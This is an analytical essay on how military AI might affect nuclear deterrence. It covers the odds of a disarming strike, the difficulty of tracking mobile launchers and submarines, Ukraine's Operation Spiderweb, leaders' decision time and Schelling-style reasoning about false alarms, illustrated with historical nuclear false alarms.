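To disarm a rival, an attacker has to find each nuclear weapon, track it, reach it in time and destroy it. AI helps most with finding and tracking. Software can search far more satellite images and intercepted signals than human analysts can, and it can pass a target from one sensor to the next without waiting for a person to notice it. Autonomous weapons make it easier to reach a moving target. A weapon that can recognise a launcher does not need its exact location at the start, because it can fly to the right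 area and search, even if the defender has jammed its radio link. Autonomy helps much less with destroying the target. A missile on a truck is easy to destroy once a weapon reaches it, but a missile in a hardened silo is still hard to destroy, even for an autonomous weapon.

All this has to happen at nearly the same moment everywhere, because the first explosions would warn the rest of the force. According to Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, the attacker would also have to stop the victim from launching on warning and shoot down most of what survived, and its leaders would have to accept a strike whose fallout, by Cold War estimates, could kill tens of millions of people.

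### Why destroying 95 per cent is not enough

If a state has 100 launchers and an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others, five launchers will survive on average. The chance that none survives is 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6 per cent. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying all 100, the attacker would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of destroying each one.

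| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.003% | 12% |
| 0.95 | 5 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 0.999 | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

Small arsenals are much easier to destroy. An attacker with a 99 per cent chance of destroying each launcher would probably destroy all of them if there were 20, but would probably miss at least one if there were 100.

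These rates cover the whole sequence from finding a launcher to destroying it. If finding, tracking, reaching and destroying each work 99 per cent of the time, the attacker destroys a given launcher only 96 per cent of the time. For an overall rate of 99.9 per cent, each step could fail only about once in 4,000 attempts.

Firing twice at each launcher makes up for some failures. Two independent shots, each with a 95 per cent chance of success, give a 99.75 per cent chance of destroying a given launcher and a 78 per cent chance of destroying all 100. But a second shot is no use against a launcher that the attacker never found. If each launcher has a 3 per cent chance of going unseen, the chance of destroying all 100 can't rise above about 5 per cent, however many weapons the attacker fires.

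The results are very different if failures are not independent, and with AI they probably would not be. The same software might examine every image and steer every weapon, so a fault in it, or a decoy that fools it, could ruin the whole attack. In an extreme case, the system destroys all 100 launchers 95 per cent of the time and none the other 5 per cent, leaving the attacker at war with an intact nuclear power. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of total success rises from 0.6 to 95 per cent. An attacker would find these odds more tempting, but it would have no good way of knowing that the chance of failure was 5 per cent and not 30.

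Missile defence would let an attacker tolerate a few surviving launchers. If each one fires one missile and the defence stops four out of five, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 0.6 per cent to 37 per cent. That interception rate is optimistic, because the retaliating country can send cheap decoys along with its warheads. In a March 2026 podcast for 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace cited a cost of about $3.5 trillion over 20 years for an American system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

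How much retaliation an attacker would tolerate is a political question. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by NIDS, a Japanese defence research institute, describes optimists who think even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, because a small probability of retaliation is enough. On that view, an attacker with a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 launchers would still be strongly deterred, since the chance that at least one survives is 99.4 per cent.

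### Missiles on the road

Russia and China carry some of their missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. If a satellite spots one of these launchers and then loses track of it, a launcher moving at 50 km/h can be up to 25 km away after 30 minutes, anywhere in a circle of about 1,960 square km. After 5 minutes, the circle covers only about 55 square km. The area grows with the square of the delay, so a delay six times as long makes the circle 36 times as large. If one warhead could cover the smaller circle, an attacker would need about 36 to cover the larger one, for each launcher it had lost track of.

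A launcher that has to keep to roads and firm ground has fewer places to go than these circles suggest. But doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could have reached in a given time, so faster launchers are better protected.

The delay includes the time to send the image, recognise the launcher, decide to fire and get a weapon there. AI can greatly speed up recognition, but the weapon still has to travel. A land-based missile takes a little under 30 minutes between the United States and Russia or China. Pimpale gives 10 minutes for a submarine-launched missile on a low trajectory to cover 2,000 km, and in that time the circle grows to about 220 square km. A drone flying at 200 km/h would need five hours to cover 1,000 km, so it would have to be nearby already or be able to find the launcher itself on arrival.

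Horowitz objects to predictions that AI will expose mobile launchers, arguing that knowing where a launcher is at one moment is not enough. The attacker still has to pass the location on and get a weapon there, and by then the launcher has moved. Tracking every launcher continuously until impact would solve the problem, but Horowitz thinks this puts a lot of faith in uncertain technologies, especially against an enemy that is trying to hide.

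The best-known argument for the other side is Lieber and Press's *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017). Counterforce means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons rather than its cities. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a Belfer Center policy brief based on the article, they note that the American-led coalition had enormous difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles in the 1991 Gulf War. Since then, the United States has acquired better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and can send what they detect to commanders much faster. Lieber and Press admit that finding mobile missiles is still a major challenge, but argue that it is getting easier.

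Radar satellites are well suited to tracking mobile missiles because they work at night and through cloud. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) examined a radar constellation then proposed by the United States and doubted that it could track China's DF-31 missiles persistently. But Li did not think the missiles were sure to survive, because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can make up for poor tracking by hitting more of the places where the missiles might be.

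*Hide and Seek* (MacDonald, 2021), a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives a more detailed estimate. MacDonald simulated constellations of radar satellites, the attacker's growing uncertainty about each launcher, and strikes on an equal and a weaker opponent. Tracking mobile missiles required 50 or more satellites, depending on conditions, at a cost of a few hundred billion dollars. The system was also vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or that states already had. MacDonald concluded that radar satellites were unlikely to do much damage to strategic stability by exposing mobile missiles.

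Part of the difficulty is that a radar satellite cannot use all its capabilities at once. According to the Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example*, one mode detects only moving targets, another has a narrow field of view, and neglecting such limits has led to inflated estimates. A parked launcher would not show up in the first mode.

The simplest ways to hide launchers, according to Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official who appeared on the podcast with Winter-Levy, include hanging netting over roads, keeping launchers in tunnels and under bridges, and building dummies. Dummies are effective even if the attacker's software is good at spotting them. Suppose 100 real launchers move among 900 dummies and the software classifies 95 per cent of each correctly. It will miss five real launchers and target 45 dummies. If the attacker sets the software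 to treat every doubtful vehicle as real, it will miss fewer launchers, but the attacker may run out of weapons.

In a crisis, the defender could also jam or destroy some of the satellites. This would be highly provocative, and it might not work for long. As Burdette (2025) points out, any one satellite's survival matters less than whether the constellation keeps working. A system of 50 expensive satellites would soon have gaps in coverage, but one with several hundred cheap ones might lose dozens and still function.

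Drones could cover some of the gaps, since they can circle over one area while a satellite only passes overhead. But over Russia or China, they would have to get through air defences and stay deep inside the country for hours. A large fleet would also be a warning that something was about to happen.

FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the search for them as two systems that evolve together. Any estimate of how vulnerable launchers are can therefore quickly become too high or too low. AI can also help the side that is hiding. *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the American military use AI for deception, among other things.

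### Submarines

Missile submarines are the hardest part of a nuclear force to destroy, and missing one could ruin an otherwise perfect attack. A single submarine can carry up to about 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

Radar hardly penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Only low-frequency sound travels far underwater, and the sea distorts it along the way. A modern submarine also makes very little noise compared with the ships and waves around it. Nuclear-powered submarines have such trouble detecting each other that they sometimes collide.

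Listening works better in places that submarines have to pass through. Soviet submarines had to reach the Atlantic through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, and they were noisier than American ones. Lieber and Press write that at times during the Cold War, the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol. Winter-Levy, who cites research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green, agrees that the US Navy was better at this from the 1960s to the 1980s than most people realise, but says it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Both claims can be right, because a navy that can follow every submarine at sea may still be unable to sink them all within minutes, and the Soviet missiles on land would have survived.

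A modern version might put sensors in the chokepoints and have uncrewed vessels follow each submarine that passed. Without a vessel following it, a submarine would soon be lost again, because at 10 km/h it could be anywhere within 240 km after a day, an area of about 180,000 square km, nearly the size of Syria.

AI could help find submarines by combining signals that are too faint to mean much separately. These include sounds, the small disturbance a steel hull makes in the Earth's magnetic field, and slight surface wakes that radar satellites might detect. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research programme that set out to collect ocean data and train software to track submarines better than people do.

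The software would still depend on machines in the water. Small underwater drones have little room for batteries, so most cannot travel far, and speeding up to keep pace with a submarine drains the batteries faster. The drones also have trouble reporting what they find, because radio does not carry through deep water and a loud sound signal would reveal the drone.

Watching the open ocean would take a very large number of sensors. If each could hear a quiet submarine 5 km away (an invented figure), covering 10 million square km, less than 3 per cent of the world's oceans, would take at least 127,000. A line of sensors across a chokepoint would need far fewer. But Horowitz thinks that detecting even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known chokepoints, would take so many sensors that better AI would not be enough without better batteries and smaller electronics.

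Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where their navies can protect them and interfere with foreign sensors. They can play recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers to create false contacts. Winter-Levy summarises a study of such measures by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

American submarines are even harder to find, because they can reach the open ocean directly from either coast. In *New Era or New Error?*, Snyder and Pelopidas (2019) argued that Lieber and Press had given no technically valid reason to think these submarines were becoming vulnerable. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Lieber and Press themselves expect the most powerful countries to be able to keep survivable forces, while weaker countries with small arsenals struggle to do so.

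### Silos and command posts

AI adds little to an attack on silos, since their positions are already known. Silos have become more vulnerable because missiles have become more accurate. Lieber and Press estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance by 2017. If misses are independent, one such warhead aimed at each of 200 silos would leave about 20 intact, and two at each would leave about two. However, the attack would destroy the missiles only if they were still in their silos when the warheads arrived, and silo-based missiles are the quickest to launch.

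An attacker who can't destroy every weapon might try to block the order to fire. In the example of 100 launchers, each with a 95 per cent chance of being destroyed, the chance of no retaliation was 0.6 per cent. If a separate attack on nuclear command has a 50 per cent chance of preventing all the surviving launchers from firing, the chance of no retaliation rises to about 50 per cent (0.006 + 0.994 × 0.5). Almost all of the improvement depends on one successful attack on command rather than on the hundreds of separate steps needed to destroy the launchers.

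States have therefore made their command systems very hard to eliminate. According to Lalwani, the American system has more than 150 parts, including satellites, radars, aircraft and ground command centres. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, where even a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon might not destroy them. AI might make mobile command posts easier to follow, but it would not help destroy a bunker whose location the attacker already knows.

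Winter-Levy thinks cyberattacks are the most plausible way for AI to endanger nuclear command, and also the hardest to assess. An attacker could not test its malware on the real network without risking discovery, and a victim that found the malware might think a nuclear attack had begun. Tests on a simulated network would be only as accurate as the attacker's knowledge of some of the world's most closely guarded systems. Still, a cyberattack that only delayed the order to retaliate could give the attacker time to find more of the remaining weapons.

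Cutting communications with nuclear forces may not prevent retaliation either. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. The letter may order retaliation. The Soviet Perimetr system was also designed to make retaliation possible if normal communications were cut.

### Ukraine's attack on Russian bomber bases

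On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to destroy nuclear-capable Russian bombers at their bases, one of which was more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) had spent more than a year and a half preparing the attack, called Operation Spiderweb. Its agents reportedly smuggled drone parts into Russia, assembled the drones and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins. Truck drivers who apparently knew nothing of the plan drove the cabins towards the bases. When the trucks arrived, the roofs opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

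The Security Service of Ukraine's *June 1, 2025* gives the number of drones as 117 and names four bases: Belaya in Siberia, Olenya in the far north, and Dyagilevo and Ivanovo in western Russia. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) adds Ukrainka, in the far east, where the attack failed because the munitions exploded on the way.

Operation Spiderweb was mainly an attack by remotely piloted drones, not autonomous weapons, since people chose most of the targets. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, said each drone had its own pilot, and the pilots seem to have flown them over Russian mobile phone networks. The drones also carried AI software that could recognise the aircraft and take over if the signal failed. Its developers had trained it on old Soviet bombers in a Ukrainian museum. Some drones lost contact and continued along a pre-programmed route, according to Aviacionline's *SBU reveals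 footage from Operation "Spiderweb" against Russian bombers*.

The SBU says it destroyed 41 aircraft, but independent evidence supports a much lower figure. Liang (2025), in *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks*, counts 12: seven Tu-95MS bombers, four Tu-22M3 bombers and an An-12 cargo plane. The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine struck fewer Russian bombers during Operation Spiderweb than estimated* (2025) reports that two American officials told Reuters Ukraine had hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about 10. The Insider's *Operation Spiderweb* counts 15 destroyed in satellite images and up to 23 hit in drone footage. The War Zone's *Confirmed Losses Of Russian Aircraft Mount After Ukrainian Drone Assault* (2025) found burn marks from five aircraft at Olenya but could confirm only three as Tu-95MS bombers, and Russian crews had already removed the remains of one of those.

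The Tu-95MS is the more important loss for Russia's nuclear forces, because it can carry nuclear weapons between continents. Liang cites an uncertain estimate that Russia had 52 of them, so the attack destroyed about 13 per cent. The SBU also claimed to have hit the newer Tu-160, but Liang found no evidence that the attack destroyed any. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95 or the Tu-22M3 and can't easily replace them.

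Spiderweb would have failed as a disarming strike. Ukraine had 18 months to prepare, achieved complete surprise and attacked large aircraft parked in the open, yet it used about ten drones for each aircraft that Liang counts as destroyed. At Dyagilevo, the drones reportedly burned only grass. Ukraine did not target Russia's silos, mobile launchers or submarines. But the attack showed that distance from the front no longer protects bombers on the ground, and that an attacker can bring cheap weapons close to a base without crossing its air defences.

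Russia's defence ministry called the attack terrorism, admitted damage at Olenya and Belaya, and said it had repelled the drones elsewhere. Vladimir Putin told Donald Trump by phone that Russia would retaliate. Under Russia's published policy, attacks that weaken its nuclear forces may justify a nuclear response, according to an article on the Russian news site Pravda.ru. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but it moved many of its bombers to more remote bases and continued its conventional missile and drone strikes on Ukraine.

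Ukraine's attack is the closest thing so far to a test of how a nuclear power reacts when drones destroy part of its nuclear force, and Russia showed restraint. But it had little reason to fear for its deterrent as a whole, since Ukraine had no nuclear weapons and no means of destroying Russia's submarines and missile silos. A similar attack by the United States during a crisis would look much more like the start of a disarming strike. The day after Ukraine's attack, General David Allvin, the US Air Force chief of staff, said that the United States might look at it and wonder what it would do in Russia's place.

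Unidentified drones have also appeared over nuclear bases in peacetime. In November 2024, the US Air Force confirmed that small drones had flown over several of its bases in England, including Lakenheath, where analysts believed it was preparing to keep nuclear bombs. A year later, Belgium's defence minister reported drones over Kleine-Brogel, where the United States is widely thought to keep nuclear bombs, and suspected espionage. In December 2025, French forces responded to reports of drones over Île Longue, the home port of France's missile submarines. Officials did not publicly identify an operator in any of these cases at the time, and some other sightings in Europe in autumn 2025 turned out to be mistakes. Hobbyists, spies and saboteurs could all use similar drones, so guards may not know a drone's purpose until it has left or exploded.

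### What a large lead in AI could change

Most of the sceptics' arguments assume that the defender has time to respond to new sensors by building decoys, quieter submarines or more launchers. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, asked whether artificial general intelligence would break the framework of nuclear deterrence. In one account of how that could happen, Pimpale suggests that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to a tenth of today's level, so a state with a large lead could build faster than its rival could adapt.

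Pimpale imagines large fleets of satellites that detect submarines, some using radar to find their wakes and others using lasers that reach 200 metres down. The wakes appear only in certain conditions and the lasers need clear weather, so underwater drones would have to follow any submarines the satellites found. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down surviving missiles. More accurate weapons could use much smaller warheads, which might reduce the deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands and make leaders less reluctant to strike.

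Pimpale thinks the obstacle to all this is expense, not physics. But the financial evidence alone does not support a tenfold saving from AI. At two American space companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development accounts for 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and administration and sales for another 21 to 22 per cent. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would still be 31 to 51 per cent of what they are today. To cut costs to a tenth, AI would also have to remove most of the cost of manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives one reason to think this is possible. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is pointing, can cost over $100,000 although its components may be worth only a few thousand.

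Even a tenfold saving might not be enough for missile defence. Pimpale gives the example of a $10 million interceptor that stops a $1 million missile. A tenfold price cut would only make the interceptor cost as much as the missile. In Pimpale's example of a defence that is cheaper than the missiles, each interceptor costs $100,000, a hundredth of the starting price.

Satellite tracking is a better candidate. At a tenth of the price, MacDonald's radar constellation would cost tens of billions of dollars, which a superpower could easily afford. But MacDonald's doubts were also about cheap countermeasures, such as nets hung over roads, which don't require advanced AI. Winter-Levy makes the same point about launchers that drive faster. Pimpale's argument works best against defences that are expensive to expand, such as submarines and silos.

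Forecasts of AI progress are a weak basis for reassurance. Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if AI and related technologies advanced faster than most experts expect. He cites a 2017 survey in which the average AI researcher thought that an algorithm would need about 45 years to do mathematical research by itself, but AI is already making discoveries in mathematics. This makes it harder to rule out a sudden advance in sonar processing or sensor design, though it does not improve the batteries of underwater drones. Winter-Levy and Lalwani are sceptical overall, but Winter-Levy thinks a breakthrough could briefly expose submarines before the defender adapted, and Lalwani says that a very rapid takeoff in AI could change the whole assessment.

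Even then, leaders would have to trust the result. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe a report that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The system might be right, but no one could fully verify its result without already knowing where every weapon was.

### Why a target may fear an attack that would fail

Uncertainty about whether a disarming strike would succeed can make an attacker cautious and still frighten its target. If an attacker has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each of its target's 100 launchers, both sides have to expect about five to survive. The attacker's leaders therefore have to expect retaliation, but the target's leaders would be relying on those five launchers to receive an order, fire and get past missile defences.

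The target also knows less about the attacker's technology than the attacker does. If the target's analysts think there is a one-in-ten chance that the rival has secretly achieved a success rate of 0.999, and that the rival's system is otherwise useless, they would put the chance of losing everything at about 9 per cent. The rival may know that its system is useless, but it could prove this only by revealing how its sensors and software work. It may also prefer to keep its enemy worried.

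If the United States was better at following Soviet submarines than most people realised, the lack of public evidence that it can follow Russian or Chinese ones today is only weak evidence that it can't. The target's planners also have reason to worry about published American strategy debates, in which Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its ability to destroy other countries' nuclear weapons.

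Submarines take years to build and stay in service for decades, so planners have to prepare for the sensors a rival might have in 2045 as well as the ones it has now. Pimpale expects large AI-assisted military projects to change other states' policies long before anyone completes them. Some responses, such as decoys and quieter submarines, would make everyone safer, but a frightened government can change its launch orders much faster than it can build a submarine.

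## How much time leaders have, and what a shorter time does to false alarms

A government can wait for an attack to land before it responds if it trusts its forces to survive. If it doubts they will, it may feel it has to decide while the missiles are still in the air, and procedures take up most of the flight time.

### The timetable for a missile attack

*The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) lists what American officials would do during the half-hour flight of a land-based missile from Russia.

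| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A satellite detects the heat of the missile's engine |
| 4 | Warning crews report no, medium or high confidence in the threat |
| 4–9 | Officers contact the president and any advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | The head of US Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president decides, while ground radars pick up the missiles (minutes 10–15) |
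| 17–20 | The president confirms their identity with a code, and the Pentagon sends the order |
| 20–22 | Launch crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode |

This leaves the president about seven minutes. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) cites analysts' estimate of less than 10 minutes, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, estimates two or three at best. Small delays elsewhere could explain much of the difference. If officers needed four more minutes to reach the president, Blair's seven minutes would shrink to three.

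The deadline depends on how long land-based missiles need to escape an attack. In Blair's timetable, they leave their silos 5 to 10 minutes after the decision. A 1975 RAND report, which the National Security Archive (2019) has published, estimated that they would reach high altitude in about seven minutes.

American submarines do not face this deadline. Blair expects them to start firing 35 to 40 minutes after the Russian launch, by which time warheads will have exploded in the United States. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress requested, argues that a president whose forces can survive has less reason to hurry. It adds that a president can always choose not to fire, although this might sometimes leave the country worse off.

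The United States uses both satellites and radars to check a warning. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explained in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that satellites look for the heat of a missile's engine, but other things in the atmosphere or on the ground can give off similar heat. Radars track the missile itself. In Blair's timetable, however, the radars report between minutes 10 and 15, so the president starts to weigh a response before they have confirmed the attack.

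Missiles fired from submarines near the coast arrive much sooner. Pimpale gives a time of 10 minutes for a 2,000 km flight on a low trajectory, so such a missile would land just as the president's briefing ended. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that one American warning system of the 1960s could give only three to seven minutes' notice of a submarine missile attack.

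At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, the Pentagon phoned Colonel William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. A radar had apparently detected a missile launch from a submarine off Oregon, but the object was part of an old rocket falling out of orbit. According to the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022), Odom told Brzezinski that the call had made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

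Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine missiles could destroy many of the country's ground-based sensors and command posts. An attacker might therefore fire these missiles at leaders and their communications while slower missiles headed for the silos. Chambers and colleagues consider an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat to decision time.

### Attacks without a missile track

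Once radars have tracked a missile, computers can predict where it will land, so leaders know roughly how long they have. They would not know this if drones attacked a base from nearby, if malware disabled a warning network, or if underwater drones ambushed submarines.

A drone flying at 100 km/h from a truck 5 km away arrives in three minutes, before warning crews in Blair's timetable have given their first judgement of a missile attack. Ukraine's drones reached Russian bomber bases in much this way. Leaders may first learn of such an attack from a report of burning aircraft. Blair thinks stealthy cruise missiles fired by Russian submarines near the American coast would also probably escape detection until they reached their targets.

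Leaders then have no time to decide what to do with the aircraft on the ground. The country could still retaliate with its silo-based missiles and submarines, but its leaders would have to guess whether and when a larger attack was coming. They might have hours or no time at all. Chambers and colleagues say a president might be under pressure either because there are only minutes to decide or because the military position is getting worse over several days.

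A cyberattack could be hard to tell from an ordinary breakdown. On 24 November 1961, Strategic Air Command, which controlled American nuclear bombers, lost contact with all three of its missile-warning radar sites, in Greenland, Alaska and England. It also lost contact with NORAD, the North American air defence command. The links were supposed to be independent, so it seemed that either an enemy had cut them or they had all failed at once by chance. Bomber crews across the United States started their engines. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, whose list of incidents draws mainly on research by the political scientist Scott Sagan, a bomber already in the air near Greenland radioed the radar site there and learned that nobody had attacked it. All the links ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

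Even that check could have failed. In January 1968, a bomber on the same kind of patrol caught fire and crashed 7 miles from the Greenland base with nuclear weapons on board. Only the conventional explosives in the weapons went off. If the accident had caused a nuclear explosion, the base's radio link, its bomb alarm and the bomber's own radio would all have indicated a successful attack.

An ambush at sea might go unnoticed for much longer than a missile attack. Missile submarines avoid transmitting because a signal could reveal their position, so a headquarters that hears nothing from one usually has no reason to worry. If it discovered that a submarine was missing, it might suspect an accident. Leaders would then have more time than in a missile attack, but the loss of a second submarine could make them fear for all the others.

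### Schelling's warning systems

In Schelling's matrix, where two sides either attack or wait, fear builds up gradually only once each side has an imperfect warning system. A crew can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull and do nothing, or mistake a seagull for a plane and set off a counter-attack. Better equipment can reduce both errors, but with the same equipment, a crew that demands less evidence will miss fewer attacks and mistake more seagulls for planes.

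R is the chance that a side identifies a real attack, so its chance of a missed attack is 1 − R. B is the chance that it attacks because of a false alarm. Schelling writes the trade-off as

B = f(R)

where B rises as R rises. Each side may also attack for some other reason, such as irrationality, with probability A. Its total chance of attacking is P = A + B − AB, which is close to A + B when both are small.

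How many false alarms a state should accept depends on how likely its rival is to attack. Suppose peace is worth 1, a successful surprise attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker and −0.5 to the victim, and each side detects 90 per cent of attacks. One state can raise its detection rate to 95 per cent by making its system more sensitive. If the rival has a 1 per cent chance of attacking, the better detection is worth 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.00025. If the state attacked by mistake, it would lose about 0.94, nearly the whole value of peace. It should therefore make the change only if the chance of a false alarm rises by no more than about 0.03 percentage points.

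If a crisis raises the rival's chance of attacking to 20 per cent, the same change is worth 0.005. Peace is also less likely to last, so the loss from a mistaken attack falls to about 0.76. The state can then justify a rise in B of about 0.7 percentage points, roughly 25 times as much as before the crisis.

But a higher B makes this state more dangerous to its rival, which has reason to make its own system more sensitive. Suppose each side raises its B by half a point for every point the other's P rises. If A goes up by one point in one country, its rival adds half a point to its B, the first country adds a quarter of a point in return, and so on. The increases shrink toward zero, leaving P about 1.3 points higher in the first country and about 0.7 points higher in its rival. If each side responds with 0.9 of a point instead, the totals are about 5.3 and 4.7 points. If each responds with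 more than a full point, every increase is larger than the last. Nobody has measured how strongly real governments respond.

A rival with a more sensitive warning system is more dangerous, but it is also harder to surprise, so a state gains less from attacking it by mistake. In Schelling's model, this reduced incentive to attack can outweigh the greater danger and lead the state to accept fewer false alarms.

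When the spiral happens, both sides are worse off than if they had agreed to use less sensitive systems. If the two sides are equally likely to attack for other reasons, the best agreement for both could be to have no warning systems at all. Such an agreement would be hard to enforce, because inspectors can examine a radar but not the instructions for interpreting its signals. The danger depends partly on how long officers would wait in an emergency to be sure. Schelling also warns that some technical improvements could lead both sides to choose settings that produce more false alarms.

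Schelling kept time fixed in this model, but his argument can be extended by assuming that accuracy takes time. With a few more minutes, officers can check another sensor or phone the base that raised the alarm, and so rule out many false alarms while missing few real attacks. Without those minutes, they have to accept more false alarms or miss more attacks.

### How much an alarm tells a leader

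An example with invented figures shows how much a few minutes could matter. Suppose that at some moment in a crisis there is a 1 in 100 chance that an attack is under way. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the time when there is no attack.

In 100,000 such moments, there would be 1,000 real attacks, and the sensor would detect 990 of them. In the other 99,000, it would give 99 false alarms. Of the 1,089 alarms, 990, or about 91 per cent, would be real.

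An independent check that detects 99 per cent of attacks and has a 1 per cent false-alarm rate would find nothing in about 98 of the 99 false alarms, but would also miss about 10 of the 990 real attacks. If it finds nothing, the chance of an attack falls from 91 to about 9 per cent. But if the check takes 8 minutes and only 6 remain, the leader has to decide without its result, when the chance of an attack is still 91 per cent.

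The same figures can go into Schelling's trade-off. A state that fires only when both sensors report an attack has an R of about 98 per cent and a B of 1 in 100,000. A state with time for only the first sensor has an R of 99 per cent and a B of 1 in 1,000. The second state catches about one more attack in 100 but is 100 times as likely to fire by mistake.

In peacetime, the same alarm is much less convincing. If the chance of an attack is 1 in 10,000 before the alarm, it is about 9 per cent afterwards, and about 0.1 per cent if the second check finds nothing. A false alarm is therefore much harder to dismiss in a crisis, even though the sensor is equally reliable in both cases.

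The second check is less useful if the same fault can affect both sensors. Suppose the second sensor repeats half of the first sensor's false alarms. In the crisis example, its confirmation raises the probability that the attack is real from 91 to only about 95 per cent, whereas an independent check would raise it to 99.9 per cent.

Drones near a bomber base would be weaker evidence than a missile alarm. Suppose they would appear in 90 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of crisis moments without an attack. Seeing them would then raise the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to about 8 per cent. That is far too low to justify a nuclear launch, but it might persuade a government to put its bombers in the air.

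### What exposed real false alarms

Warning crews deal with most false alarms before anyone senior hears about them. Hart and Goldwater report that American command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about sensor readings between January 1979 and June 1980. They held another 147, nearly two a week, to assess possible threats to North America. Only four incidents led to a threat assessment conference, which brings in more senior officers. None led to a missile attack conference, which would have included the president.

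The best-known false alarms lasted from a few minutes to more than half an hour.

| Incident | How long it lasted | What exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Volk Field, Wisconsin, October 1962 | Probably a few minutes | A call to the base where the alarm began |
| NORAD, 9 November 1979 | 6 to 8 minutes | Satellites and radars showed no missiles |
| NORAD, 3 June 1980 | 32 minutes | No sensor showed missiles, and command posts saw different numbers |
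| NORAD, 6 June 1980 | 17 minutes | No sensor showed missiles |
| Soviet satellite warning, September 1983 | Minutes, with an estimated 8 to 15 available for checks | An officer doubted a warning of only five missiles that radar did not confirm |
| Norwegian rocket, January 1995 | A few minutes to half an hour | The rocket was not heading for Russia |
| Hawaii, January 2018 | 38 minutes | Civil defence officials confirmed that there was no missile |

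The Volk Field alarm came during the Cuban missile crisis. A guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm at several other bases. At Volk Field, faulty wiring instead sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots knew that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they thought war had begun. An officer phoned Duluth, learned of the mistake and drove onto the runway to stop the fighters.

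The fighters carried small nuclear missiles for use against Soviet aircraft. Sagan said in an interview for Racket's *The Duluth Bear That Could've Blown Up the World* (2021) that there were still "many steps" between takeoff and all-out nuclear war. But he considered it risky to have nuclear weapons in the air with only one pilot in control of each aircraft.

On 9 November 1979, data simulating a large Soviet attack appeared on the live screens at NORAD and other command posts. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes a display with all the features of an attack on American command centres, bombers and missiles. According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the simulation ran for three minutes and NORAD needed eight to conclude that there was no attack. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*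 (2015) says NORAD needed six. In that time, ten fighters took off, and so did the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board.

Press reports blamed a staff member for loading the wrong tape. The GAO, Congress's audit office, later wrote that test data had entered the live system by mistake. But NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), told the Air Force that four months of tests had not reproduced the exact failure, and that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both.

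The false alarms of May and June 1980 came from a faulty chip worth 46 cents. NORAD tested its communication links to other command posts by continuously sending messages that normally reported zero missiles. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. According to *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, on 3 June the screen at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles, then 200, and after six minutes 2,020. Less than two minutes after the first warning, the command ordered bomber crews to go to their aircraft and start the engines.

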